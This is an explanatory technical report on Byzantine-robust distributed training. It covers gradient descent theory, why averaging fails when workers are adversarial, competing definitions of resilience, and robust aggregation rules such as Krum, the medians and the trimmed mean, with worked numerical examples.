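# Provably robust machine learning with adversarial workers: the guarantees and their proofs

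## Training a model with workers that may misbehave

Distributed machine learning means training one model on many machines, either because a single machine would take too long or because the data sits with owners who would rather not hand it over. Every machine contributes to the shared model, so one that sends wrong results can spoil it for everyone. Byzantine machine learning is the study of how to train an accurate model despite such machines, which the primer *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2023) describes as holding corrupt data or behaving arbitrarily. Much of the theory dates from 2017, when Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed, in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, what they argued was the first provably resilient version of the standard training algorithm.

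### Distributed gradient descent

A model here is a list of $d$ numbers, its parameters, written as a vector $\theta$. A loss $\ell(\theta; x)$ measures how badly the model with those parameters does on a data point $x$, for instance the squared difference between a predicted price and the real one. There are $n$ machines, or workers. Worker $i$ holds $m$ data points $x_1^{(i)}, \dots, x_m^{(i)}$, and its local loss is the average over them:

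$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \ell(\theta; x_k^{(i)}).$$

If all workers are reliable, the aim is to make the average of the $n$ local losses as small as possible. The tool for this is the gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss in each parameter, $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\theta_1, \dots, \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\theta_d)$. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small enough step the other way lowers the loss. Distributed gradient descent repeats three operations:

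1. A central server sends the current parameters $\theta_{t-1}$ to every worker.
2. Each worker computes the gradient of its own loss at that point, $g_t^{(i)} = \nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_{t-1})$, and sends it back.
3. The server averages the gradients and takes a step of size $\gamma$, the learning rate: $\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_t^{(i)}$.

The average of the workers' gradients is the gradient of their average loss, so the server takes the same step it would take if it held all the data, and the workers don't have to send their raw data.

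In practice, a worker usually computes its gradient on a small random sample of its data, which takes less computation but makes the gradient noisier. This version is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and averaging the workers' gradients reduces the noise. *Introduction to Robust Machine-Learning* (Pinot and Gupta, 2023) gives the textbook result for well-behaved losses: after $T$ steps with $n$ workers, the remaining error is of order $\sigma^2/(nT)$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of one worker's gradient noise. Ten times as many workers therefore reach the same accuracy in about a tenth of the steps. Any method that replaces the plain average may lose some of that speedup.

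### What the shape of the loss allows

How large a step the server can safely take depends on how sharply the loss bends. A loss is $L$-smooth if its gradient never changes faster than $L$ times the distance moved:

$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta') - \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\| \le L\,\|\theta' - \theta\| \quad \text{for all } \theta, \theta'.$$

With a learning rate of $1/L$, each step on an $L$-smooth loss lowers it by at least $\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\|^2/(2L)$, so the loss keeps falling until the gradient is close to zero. A point where $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta) = 0$ is a stationary point.

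A stationary point can be a saddle, or a local minimum far above the best achievable loss. But finding the global minimum of a general non-convex loss, the kind that neural networks have, is NP-hard, so Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, settle for an approximate stationary point, where the squared length of the gradient is below some small number.

More is possible when the loss has a better shape. A loss is $\mu$-strongly convex if it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as a parabola of curvature $\mu$:

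$$\mathcal{L}(\theta') \ge \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \langle\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta), \theta' - \theta\rangle + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta' - \theta\|^2.$$

Such a loss has a single minimum and no other stationary point. The condition is demanding, though. Ordinary least-squares regression breaks it as soon as there are more parameters than data points, because some directions are then flat. A weaker condition, which Polyak proposed in 1963, is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality. Writing $\mathcal{L}_*$ for the smallest value of the loss, it reads

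$$2\mu\,(\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_*) \le \|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\|^2.$$

The PL condition means that the gradient can be small only where the loss is near its minimum. Every stationary point is then a global minimum, though there may be many. *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) shows that strong convexity implies PL with the same $\mu$, and that least squares satisfies PL even when it is not strongly convex. The paper also gives a non-convex example, $x^2 + 3\sin^2 x$, which satisfies PL with $\mu = 1/32$.

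The proof that gradient descent works under PL takes two lines, and it is worth having in view, since proofs about misbehaving workers start from the same place. Smoothness gives the drop per step, and PL converts the gradient into excess loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_{t-1}) \le -\frac{1}{2L}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t-1})\|^2 \le -\frac{\mu}{L}\,(\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t-1}) - \mathcal{L}_*).$$

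So each step multiplies the excess loss by at most $1 - \mu/L$, and the excess loss approaches zero as the number of steps grows. If $L$ is a hundred times $\mu$, each step removes at least 1% of what remains, and about 460 steps are enough to bring the excess loss down to 1% of its starting value.

Karimi and colleagues point out that deep neural networks typically have stationary points that are not optimal, so PL does not hold across their whole parameter space. Theorems that assume PL can bound the loss itself, but those meant to cover neural networks usually bound only the size of the gradient.

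### Byzantine workers

Everything so far assumed that workers send the gradients they should. A Byzantine worker may send anything. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the paper above, assumes that such workers also know the server's rule for combining messages, know the vectors that the other workers send, and can collude. The remaining workers, called honest, follow the protocol. Up to $f$ of the $n$ workers are Byzantine, and the server does not know which.

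The term "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, while traitors among them "may do anything they wish". The same three researchers had posed the problem earlier, without the name, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Lamport recalls that the generals were Albanian until a colleague warned him that Albanians might read the paper, and that the paper was written mainly to give the problem its new name.

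In the generals' problem, there is no trusted commander, and a traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. Lamport and colleagues proved that with ordinary unsigned messages, the loyal generals can reach agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. In distributed training, every worker reports to one server, which the standard theory assumes is trustworthy. Nobody has to reconcile conflicting versions of a message, and the limit is instead one half, since no method can give a meaningful guarantee in general when half or more of the workers are Byzantine. The server could still fail, so Blanchard and colleagues suggest running several copies of it. *Genuinely distributed Byzantine machine learning*, by El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, studies the case where no component is assumed to be trustworthy.

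What the learning theory takes over from 1982 is the other half of the generals' task. Besides agreement, Lamport and colleagues wanted a small number of traitors to be unable to push the loyal generals into a bad plan, but they did not try to define a bad plan. For a model there is a natural definition. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of honest workers, $n - f$ of them. The honest loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\mathcal{L}_i(\theta),$$

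and a model is bad to the extent that its honest loss is higher than it needs to be. The average over all $n$ workers would be useless as a target, since a Byzantine worker can claim to have any data it likes.

In this model, training proceeds in synchronous rounds, so the server can tell when a message is missing. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) counts a silent worker as Byzantine. In the work of Blanchard and colleagues, the server treats a missing message as the zero vector.

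### Where bad messages come from

The definition of an adversary covers anything that makes a worker's message wrong, including attacks and, more mundanely, hardware faults. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without raising an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to such faults during 54 days of training a large language model. The damage is hard to predict from the size of the error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that a local fault could cause a brief spike in the loss or a lasting drift in the parameters. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some faults with a large immediate effect fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and cause permanent damage. A theory that allows workers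 to send any message does not need to distinguish these cases.

Bad data is another source. A worker can follow the protocol to the letter on mislabelled, irrelevant or deliberately poisoned examples, and its gradient will be wrong even though its arithmetic is right. (An attacker who can only corrupt data is weaker than one who can send arbitrary vectors.)

Workers may also be malicious, which matters more as training opens up to strangers. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model that volunteers trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, with no list of approved participants. *Agora* (2026) reports a similar open run in which 330 contributor nodes trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days. Neither run exactly matches the textbook setting, in which every worker sends a full gradient each round. Peers in the first run exchanged heavily compressed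 updates at long intervals, and much of the second report is about participants that join and leave without warning. But when anyone may join a run, it would be odd to assume that every update is honest.

A single worst-case definition covers all of these causes, because a guarantee that holds against a colluding, all-knowing attacker also holds against a broken chip. The guarantee may be far too pessimistic for a broken chip, though, and it applies only while the number of bad workers stays under the limit. A bug in code that every worker runs can make all $n$ of them wrong together, and no way of combining their messages can correct that.

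### Why averaging fails

Suppose five workers each send a single number. The four honest ones send 1, 2, 3 and 4, whose mean is 2.5. The fifth sends 100. The server's average is then $110/5 = 22$, far above anything an honest worker sent.

Suppose each worker holds one number $a_i$ and has the loss $\frac12(\theta - a_i)^2$, with gradient $\theta - a_i$, so that training amounts to estimating a mean. With the four honest workers alone, gradient descent converges to $\theta = 2.5$, where the honest workers' average loss is 0.625. If the fifth worker behaves as though its number were 100, gradient descent converges to $\theta = 22$, and the honest workers' average loss is 190.75. More steps do not help, because the algorithm has already converged to the wrong value.

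If the fifth worker knows that the others' messages add up to 10, it can also set the average to any target $U$ by sending $5U - 10$. When the messages are gradients, sending $-10$ makes the average zero, and training stops. Sending $-22.5$ makes the average $-2.5$, the reverse of the honest mean, and the server updates the model in the direction that increases the loss.

Blanchard and colleagues prove the general statement. Let the server combine the vectors $V_1, \dots, V_n$ with any fixed non-zero weights, $F = \sum_i \lambda_i V_i$, and let worker $n$ be Byzantine. For any vector $U$, that worker sends

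$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}V_i.$$

Substituting this into $F$ cancels every honest contribution and leaves $F = U$, so one adversarial worker has complete control whether there are five workers or a thousand. With equal weights, shifting the average by $\Delta$ from the honest mean requires a message $n\Delta$ away from that mean. Adding honest workers only increases the required distance, and the protocol does not limit how far away a message can be.

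The server could remove the bad worker's influence by giving it a weight of zero if it knew which worker was bad. If the server instead fixes some weights at zero in advance, it still trusts the remaining workers, any one of which may be Byzantine.

The proof assumes that the attacker knows the other workers' vectors. This is fairly realistic, since a worker with similar data can estimate the honest gradients from its own. Averaging is unsafe even without this knowledge, because a large enough random vector still moves the model far off, although the attacker can't control where it ends up.

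The classical defence against faulty machines is replication, in which several machines do the same work and compare results. Blanchard and colleagues explain that this fits badly here because the work is no longer divided if all workers process the same sample. If each worker uses its own data, the others can't check that its proposed update came from real data. The remaining option is for the server to combine the messages with a non-linear rule instead of the average, such as the median, which returns 3 in the example.

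### What a guarantee has to specify

Whether such a replacement "works" depends on what exactly its designer claims. Anyone who states a guarantee has to settle four things:

1. What the adversary may do. Blanchard's Byzantine workers see everything and send anything. A guarantee against attackers who can only alter training data covers much less.
2. What honest workers are like. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest gradients are independent, unbiased estimates of one common gradient, with noise that is small compared with the gradient itself. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, let honest workers hold different data and instead put a bound on how far their gradients disagree. Without some such bound, a Byzantine worker could pass for an honest one with unusual data.
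3. How success is measured. The result may bound the excess honest loss, or only the gradient of the honest loss, and it may concern the training data or data the model has never seen.
4. How many Byzantine workers the method tolerates. The rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose requires $2f + 2 < n$, so with ten workers it can cope with three. The general limit $f < n/2$ would allow four.

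## What it means for a learning algorithm to be robust

The standard definition of robustness puts one number, $\varepsilon$, on the damage that $f$ Byzantine workers can do. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues call a distributed algorithm $(f, \varepsilon)$-resilient if it outputs a model $\hat\theta$ with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\hat\theta) - \mathcal{L}_{*,\mathcal{H}} \le \varepsilon,$$

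where $\mathcal{L}_{*,\mathcal{H}}$ is the smallest value of the honest loss. For non-convex losses, *Fixing by Mixing* uses the same name for a condition on the gradient:

$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\hat\theta)\|^2 \le \varepsilon.$$

The symbol $\varepsilon$ may therefore mean different things in different papers. When the honest loss is $L$-smooth, an excess loss of at most $\varepsilon$ implies a squared gradient norm of at most $2L\varepsilon$. Conversely, a squared gradient norm of at most $\varepsilon$ implies an excess loss of at most $\varepsilon/(2\mu)$, but only under the PL condition.

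### The order of the choices

Neither inequality shows who chooses what, and in which order. Written out in full, the definition works like a game:

1. The designer fixes the algorithm and $\varepsilon$, knowing $n$, $f$ and the class of problems that may come up.
2. An adversary picks the honest losses from that class, picks which $n-f$ workers are honest, and decides everything that the other $f$ workers send, in reaction to what the honest ones send.
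3. The inequality has to hold for every choice that the adversary could make.

The definition fixes the algorithm before the honest set, so a single output has to be good for every honest set that could have produced the messages. If the honest set were fixed first, the task would be trivial, since the designer could average over the honest workers.

Suppose again that each worker holds one number $a_i$ and has the loss $\frac12(\theta - a_i)^2$, so the honest loss is lowest at the mean of the honest numbers. The server receives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one of the five workers may be Byzantine. The honest mean is 2.5 if the 0 is false and 1.5 if the 4 is false. The remaining four numbers are equally spread out in both cases, so the server has no reason to prefer either. Answering 2 leaves an excess loss of 0.125 in both cases, and no algorithm can guarantee less.

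Suppose the server receives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100. The median, 3, is a good answer if the 100 is false. But if the 1 is false, the honest numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 100, their mean is 27.25, and the excess loss at 3 is about 294. Replacing the 100 with a larger number can make this loss arbitrarily large, so no finite $\varepsilon$ is possible unless the class of problems limits how far honest workers disagree. For example, a class that allows a variance of at most 1.25, the variance of 1, 2, 3 and 4, excludes 2, 3, 4 and 100 as an honest set.

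Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, use the name $(f, \varepsilon)$-resilience for another condition: the output must lie within distance $\varepsilon$ of a minimiser of the honest loss. They object that both forms above depend on the units of the loss. If every loss is multiplied by ten, the excess loss grows tenfold and the squared gradient a hundredfold, but the minimiser does not move. Distance avoids this problem but is hard to control without convexity, and their theorems about gradient descent assume that the honest loss is strongly convex.

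### Requiring only a good direction

The older definition of Blanchard and colleagues concerns the server's rule for combining vectors, in a single round, and leaves the final model aside. Let the honest vectors be independent, with mean $g$ (the true gradient) and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $F$ be the output of the rule. The rule is $(\alpha, f)$-resilient, for an angle $\alpha$ below 90 degrees, if whatever the $f$ Byzantine workers send,

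$$\langle \mathbb{E}F, g\rangle \ge (1 - \sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 > 0,$$

and if, in addition, the second, third and fourth moments of $\|F\|$ stay within limits set by the moments of an honest vector. The inequality makes the average step go downhill, and the moment condition prevents rare, enormous steps from undoing the progress.

The angle comes from a picture. If $\mathbb{E}F$ lies in a ball around $g$ of radius $\|g\|\sin\alpha$, then it points within an angle $\alpha$ of $g$, and the inequality follows. (Strictly, the inequality by itself controls only the component of $\mathbb{E}F$ along $g$, so a vector with a large sideways component could satisfy it at a wider angle.)

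Blanchard and colleagues proposed the rule Krum, which outputs the received vector that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. They prove that its expected output is within $\eta\sigma$ of $g$, where

$$\eta^2 = 2(n-f) + \frac{2f\,\big((f+1)(n-f-1) - 1\big)}{n-2f-2}.$$

Krum is therefore $(\alpha, f)$-resilient with $\sin\alpha = \eta\sigma/\|g\|$, provided that $2f + 2 < n$ and

$$\eta\,\sigma < \|g\|.$$

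Their paper measures noise per coordinate, so its condition has an extra factor of $\sqrt d$. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) restates the condition using the total variance, as this report does.

This condition is demanding. With ten workers, three of them Byzantine, $\eta$ is about 9.1, so the standard deviation of the noise must stay below 11% of the gradient's length. Averaging over a batch of $b$ examples divides $\sigma$ by $\sqrt b$, so a worker whose noise on one example is as large as the gradient would need batches of at least 84 examples. With a hundred workers, thirty of them Byzantine, $\eta$ is about 59 and the batch must exceed 3,500 examples.

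The problem gets worse as training succeeds, because the gradient shrinks towards zero and the sampling noise usually doesn't. Once $\|g\| \le \eta\sigma$, the ball of radius $\eta\sigma$ around $g$ contains the zero vector, and usually vectors that point opposite to $g$. The proof then no longer rules out an average step that goes uphill. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that Byzantine workers can exploit the noise here, and they interpret their convergence theorem to mean that the parameters reach a basin where the loss is "almost flat". In the gradient form of $(f, \varepsilon)$-resilience, that basin would correspond to $\varepsilon = \eta^2\sigma^2$, or $83\sigma^2$ in the example with ten workers.

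The formal theorem is stronger than this interpretation because it shows that the gradients converge to zero, but it assumes $\eta\sigma(\theta) \le \|g(\theta)\|\sin\alpha$ at every $\theta$. The right-hand side is zero at a stationary point, so the noise must vanish there. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) lists this "vanishing variance" among the assumptions that often fail in practice.

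Measurements suggest that the noise can be too large relative to the gradient even early in training. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) compared the two over the first 100 steps for minimum diameter averaging, a rule that requires the noise to be small enough relative to the gradient's length. Batches of 32 examples met this requirement with one Byzantine worker but not with five. Theorists have since adopted conditions that compare a rule's error with the spread of the honest vectors, regardless of the gradient's length. *Byzantine Machine Learning* describes one of these, $(f, \kappa)$-robustness, as the currently accepted notion.

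### Requiring the exact minimiser

Exact fault tolerance requires the output to minimise the honest loss with no error. Gupta and Vaidya proved in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* (2020) that this is possible if and only if the honest losses have a certain redundancy. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) states this condition, called $2f$-redundancy, in terms of honest workers only: every group of at least $n - 2f$ of them must have the same set of minimisers as all the honest workers together.

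The example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 does not meet this condition. There $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, so the mean of any three honest workers' numbers must equal the mean of all four, but removing the 4 lowers the mean from 2.5 to 2. For losses of this kind, the condition is met only if all honest workers have the same number.

The $2f$-redundancy condition can hold even when each worker's data determine only part of the answer. Suppose four sensors, one of them possibly Byzantine, are used to locate the point $(1, 2)$. The sensors measure $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$, $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ and $\theta_1 - \theta_2$, so the true readings are 1, 2, 3 and $-1$, and each loss is the squared error of a sensor's own reading. One true reading is consistent with a whole line of points, but any two determine $(1, 2)$. Since $n - 2f = 2$, this is exactly $2f$-redundancy.

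Suppose the fourth sensor falsely reports 5. The server looks for three readings that fit a single point exactly. The three honest readings fit $(1, 2)$. Any other three readings include two honest ones, which determine $(1, 2)$, so the false reading doesn't fit. The server recovers the right point whatever the fourth sensor sends. But if the third sensor is honest and reads 3.1 because of noise, the first two sensors give $(1, 2)$ while the first and third give $(1, 2.1)$, and exact tolerance is lost.

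*Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) describes redundancy as easy to achieve in distributed sensing and in learning with homogeneous data. Liu and colleagues agree that it holds when all workers share one data distribution, but add that this is rare in practice. Even then, their argument concerns the expected loss over the distribution. Workers that each average their loss over $m$ sampled points will generally have slightly different minimisers, so redundancy is only approximate for the honest loss used here.

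Liu and colleagues therefore relax the condition to $(2f, \varepsilon)$-redundancy, which allows the minimisers of any $n - f$ workers and those of any $n - 2f$ among them to differ by a distance of up to $\varepsilon$. They prove that this property is necessary for getting within $\varepsilon$ of the honest minimiser and sufficient for getting within $2\varepsilon$.

The proof of necessity generalises the example of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If removing some honest workers moves the minimiser, Byzantine workers can take their place and move it the same distance further in the same direction. In the example, removing the 4 moves the mean from 2.5 to 2, and adding a false 0 moves it to 1.5. The honest mean could be either 2.5 or 1.5, so any output is at least 0.5 away from one of them.

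To prove sufficiency, suppose each worker sends its entire loss function. For every set of $n - f$ workers, the server computes a minimiser and its distance from the minimiser of each subset of $n - 2f$ workers. It outputs the minimiser whose largest such distance is smallest. The largest distance for the honest set is at most $\varepsilon$, so the same holds for the chosen set. The chosen set also contains at least $n - 2f$ honest workers. The output is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimiser for those honest workers, which is itself within $\varepsilon$ of the minimiser for the full honest set, so the output is within $2\varepsilon$ of the full honest set's minimiser. With $n = 20$ and $f = 5$, the server would have to examine 15,504 sets with 3,003 subsets each, and Liu and colleagues say the algorithm is not practical.

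### Requiring only a bounded output

Classical robust statistics starts from a much weaker requirement, that corrupted observations cannot push an estimate arbitrarily far away. The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of corrupted observations that can do so. Below that fraction, the estimate stays within some finite distance, which may be very large.

The median of 1, 2, 3, 4 and any fifth number lies between 2 and 3. An estimator that adds 1,000 to the median has the same breakdown point, but its output lies between 1,002 and 1,003, where the excess loss is about 500,000. An estimator that ignores the data and always returns zero never breaks down at all. The breakdown point limits how far an attacker can move an estimate, and a separate argument has to show that the estimate was any good to begin with. (Newer work on estimating a mean from corrupted data does aim for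 accuracy.)

Bounding each update does not even keep the model bounded during training. Suppose the server averages the messages and rescales the average to length one whenever it is longer. Each step then has length at most the learning rate $\gamma$, but one Byzantine worker can still choose the direction of every step. Over $T$ rounds, it can move the model a distance of $\gamma T$ in the wrong direction.

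### Which runs, and which model

Two algorithms with the same $\varepsilon$ can have different guarantees, because the inequality may hold on every run or only on average, and the server may return the last model or an earlier one.

If honest workers compute full gradients and the server makes no random choices, a bound can hold always. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps with learning rate $1/L$,

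$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\hat\theta)\|^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L}{T}\,E_0.$$

Here $E_0$ is the excess honest loss of the model at the start of training, $G^2$ is an upper bound on the variance among the honest workers' gradients, and $\kappa$ is a constant that is smaller for more accurate aggregation rules.

When workers compute gradients on random samples, an unlucky draw can spoil any run, so most theorems bound an average over runs. Farhadkhani and colleagues require $\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta)\|^2 \le \varepsilon$ for every behaviour of the Byzantine workers, where the expectation is over the algorithm's randomness and $\mathcal{L}$ is the expected loss over a distribution that all honest workers share. They call an algorithm optimally resilient if it achieves this for any $f < n/2$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, given enough steps.

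A high-probability guarantee has the form "with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the squared gradient is at most $\varepsilon$". A bound on the expectation implies such a guarantee by Markov's inequality, but to cover 99% of runs, $\varepsilon$ has to be a hundred times the bound on the expectation. A high-probability guarantee does not imply a bound on the expectation. If the squared gradient is zero on 99% of runs and a million on the rest, the guarantee holds with $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, but the expectation is 10,000.

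The source of the randomness also matters. In bucketing, an earlier method, the server groups the messages at random and averages each group before aggregating the results. Allouah and colleagues object that this helps in expectation but greatly weakens the worst-case guarantee, since the server may draw a bad grouping.

A theorem about the best iterate can hold even when the last iterate, the model people normally deploy, is poor. Suppose the squared norm of the honest gradient is 9, 4, 0.01 and 6 at four successive models. The best iterate has 0.01, the average over iterates is about 4.75, and the last iterate has 6. The server has no access to the honest gradient, so it can't pick out the best iterate. The algorithm in *Fixing by Mixing* instead returns the model at which the aggregated gradient was shortest, which is safe because a robust rule keeps the aggregate close to the honest gradient.

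Farhadkhani and colleagues have the server return one of the $T$ models at random. The expected squared gradient of that model equals the average over all $T$ models, so a bound on the average also applies to the returned model in expectation. Returning the average of the models' parameters instead is safe for convex losses, because the loss at the average is never above the average loss. This can fail for nonconvex losses. For $(\theta^2 - 1)^2$, the models $1$ and $-1$ both have zero loss, but their average, $0$, has a loss of 1.

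The results discussed so far combine these choices differently:

| Result | What it bounds | On which runs | For which model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues, Krum | Gradient | Almost surely (probability 1) | The iterates in the limit |
| Liu and colleagues, gradient descent | Distance to the honest minimiser | Always | The iterates in the limit |
| Farhadkhani and colleagues | Squared gradient | In expectation | A random iterate |
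| Allouah and colleagues, *Fixing by Mixing* | Squared gradient | Always | The iterate with the shortest aggregate |

Bounds on the limit of the iterates require strong conditions. Liu and colleagues analyse a server that discards the $f$ longest gradients and sums the rest. Their theorem requires $\frac{f}{n}\left(1 + \frac{2L}{\mu}\right) < 1$, so the fraction of Byzantine workers must be below $1/3$ when $L = \mu$ and below $1/21$ when $L = 10\mu$.

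### An algorithm that never moves

An algorithm that ignores every message and returns its starting point $\theta_0$ is $(f, \varepsilon)$-resilient for any $f$, because Byzantine workers cannot influence it. Its $\varepsilon$ is the excess honest loss at $\theta_0$, or the squared gradient there. This doesn't contradict the theorem that resilience is impossible when half or more of the workers are Byzantine, because that theorem covers problems whose minimiser may lie arbitrarily far from $\theta_0$, and no single $\varepsilon$ works for all of them. On any particular problem, however, this algorithm has a finite $\varepsilon$, so a resilience theorem is useful only if it guarantees a smaller one.

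The bound from *Fixing by Mixing* does not always guarantee an improvement over the starting point. For honest numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, we have $L = 1$ and $G^2 = 1.25$, so the part of the bound that remains after many steps is $5\kappa$. With five workers, one of them Byzantine, no rule can have a $\kappa$ below $1/3$, so this part is at least 1.67. If training starts at $\theta_0 = 0$, the squared gradient is 6.25, and the theorem guarantees an improvement for any rule with $\kappa < 1.25$. If training starts at $\theta_0 = 2$, the squared gradient is already 0.25, which is smaller than the bound for any rule, so the theorem does not guarantee an improvement.

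More generally, the long-run bound is informative only if $4\kappa G^2$ is smaller than the squared honest gradient at the start. This is less likely when training starts from a good model or when honest workers' gradients differ a lot. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues report that $G^2$ can be so large in practice that bounds proportional to it are uninformative. Training must also run long enough. Smoothness alone limits the initial squared gradient to $2L$ times the initial excess loss, and the last term of the theorem's bound is $4L/T$ times that loss, so for $T \le 2$ the theorem's bound is no tighter than the one smoothness already gives at the start.

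Comparing $\varepsilon$ with its value at the start also resolves the objection about units. Multiplying every loss by ten multiplies the excess losses of the starting and final models by ten, so their ratio stays the same.

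## Aggregation rules and how their robustness is measured

*Fixing by Mixing* bounds the long-run error by $4\kappa G^2$. The server can influence only $\kappa$ in this bound, through its choice of aggregation rule, so much of the theory is about finding rules with a small $\kappa$.

### Four common rules

Write $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the vectors that the server receives. Krum returns the one with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours:

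$$\text{Krum}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = x_{k}, \qquad k \in \arg\min_{j} \sum_{i\in\mathcal{N}_j}\|x_j - x_i\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{N}_j$ contains the $n-f$ vectors nearest to $x_j$, including $x_j$ itself. (This is the version that Allouah and colleagues analyse. The original leaves out one more vector.)

The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each coordinate separately. Writing $[x]_k$ for the $k$-th coordinate of $x$,

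$$[\text{CWMed}(x_1,\dots,x_n)]_k = \text{median}([x_1]_k, \dots, [x_n]_k).$$

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the $n$ values in each coordinate, drops the $f$ smallest and the $f$ largest, and averages the rest. If the sorted values in coordinate $k$ are $v_{k,1} \le v_{k,2} \le \dots \le v_{k,n}$, then coordinate $k$ of the output is

$$\text{CWTM}_k = \frac{v_{k,f+1} + v_{k,f+2} + \dots + v_{k,n-f}}{n-2f}.$$

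The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the received vectors:

$$\text{GM}(x_1,\dots,x_n) \in \arg\min_{y} \sum_{i=1}^n \|y - x_i\|.$$

Squaring the distances in this formula would give the plain average. Without the square, each vector pulls on the output with the same strength regardless of its distance, so a Byzantine worker gains little by sending a very large vector.

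On the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 with $f = 1$, both medians and the trimmed mean return 3. Krum returns either 2 or 3, which tie with a total squared distance of 6.

In higher dimensions, the two medians can differ. For the vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, the geometric median is their average, $(\frac13,\frac13,\frac13)$. The coordinate-wise median is $(0,0,0)$, which lies outside the triangle the three vectors form.

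### Comparing the error with the honest spread

Allouah and colleagues call a rule $F$ $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any set $S$ of $n-f$ of the workers,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average over $S$. The right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the variance of the vectors in $S$. The inequality has to hold for every $S$ because the server doesn't know which set is the honest one.

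For the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the squared error is 0.2 times the honest variance if the 100 is false. If the 1 is false, the squared error is about 588, but the honest variance is about 1,765, so the ratio is 0.333. The definition allows large errors when the honest workers disagree a lot, so a finite $\kappa$ is possible without any limit on the data. The limit on the data enters later, through $G$.

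The definition does not depend on the model, the loss or the distribution of the gradients, so one can establish a rule's $\kappa$ without training anything. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out a necessary condition for satisfying their own, similar definition, and it applies here too. If all the honest vectors are identical, their spread is zero, so the output must equal them.

The plain average fails this check, and so does the rule that discards the $f$ longest vectors, although Liu and colleagues proved that it converges under stronger conditions. If four honest workers send 10 and the Byzantine worker sends 0, the server discards one of the tens, and the average of the rest is 7.5. The framework also excludes methods that use more than the workers' messages. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of methods that score workers' trustworthiness,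 which typically need clean data at the server.

Two older definitions follow from $(f, \kappa)$-robustness. Farhadkhani and colleagues call a rule $(f, \lambda)$-resilient averaging if

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\| \le \lambda \max_{i,j\in S}\|x_i - x_j\|$$

for every $S$, so that the yardstick is the largest distance between two honest vectors. The variance of a set equals half the average squared distance over all pairs, and is therefore at most half the largest squared distance. Any $(f, \kappa)$-robust rule thus satisfies this definition with $\lambda = \sqrt{\kappa/2}$.

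In the other direction, a given $\lambda$ implies $\kappa = 2(n-f)\lambda^2$, which grows with the number of workers. If 99 honest workers send 0 and another honest worker sends 10, the largest distance between their values is 10 but the variance is only 0.99, so a bound in terms of distance can be much looser.

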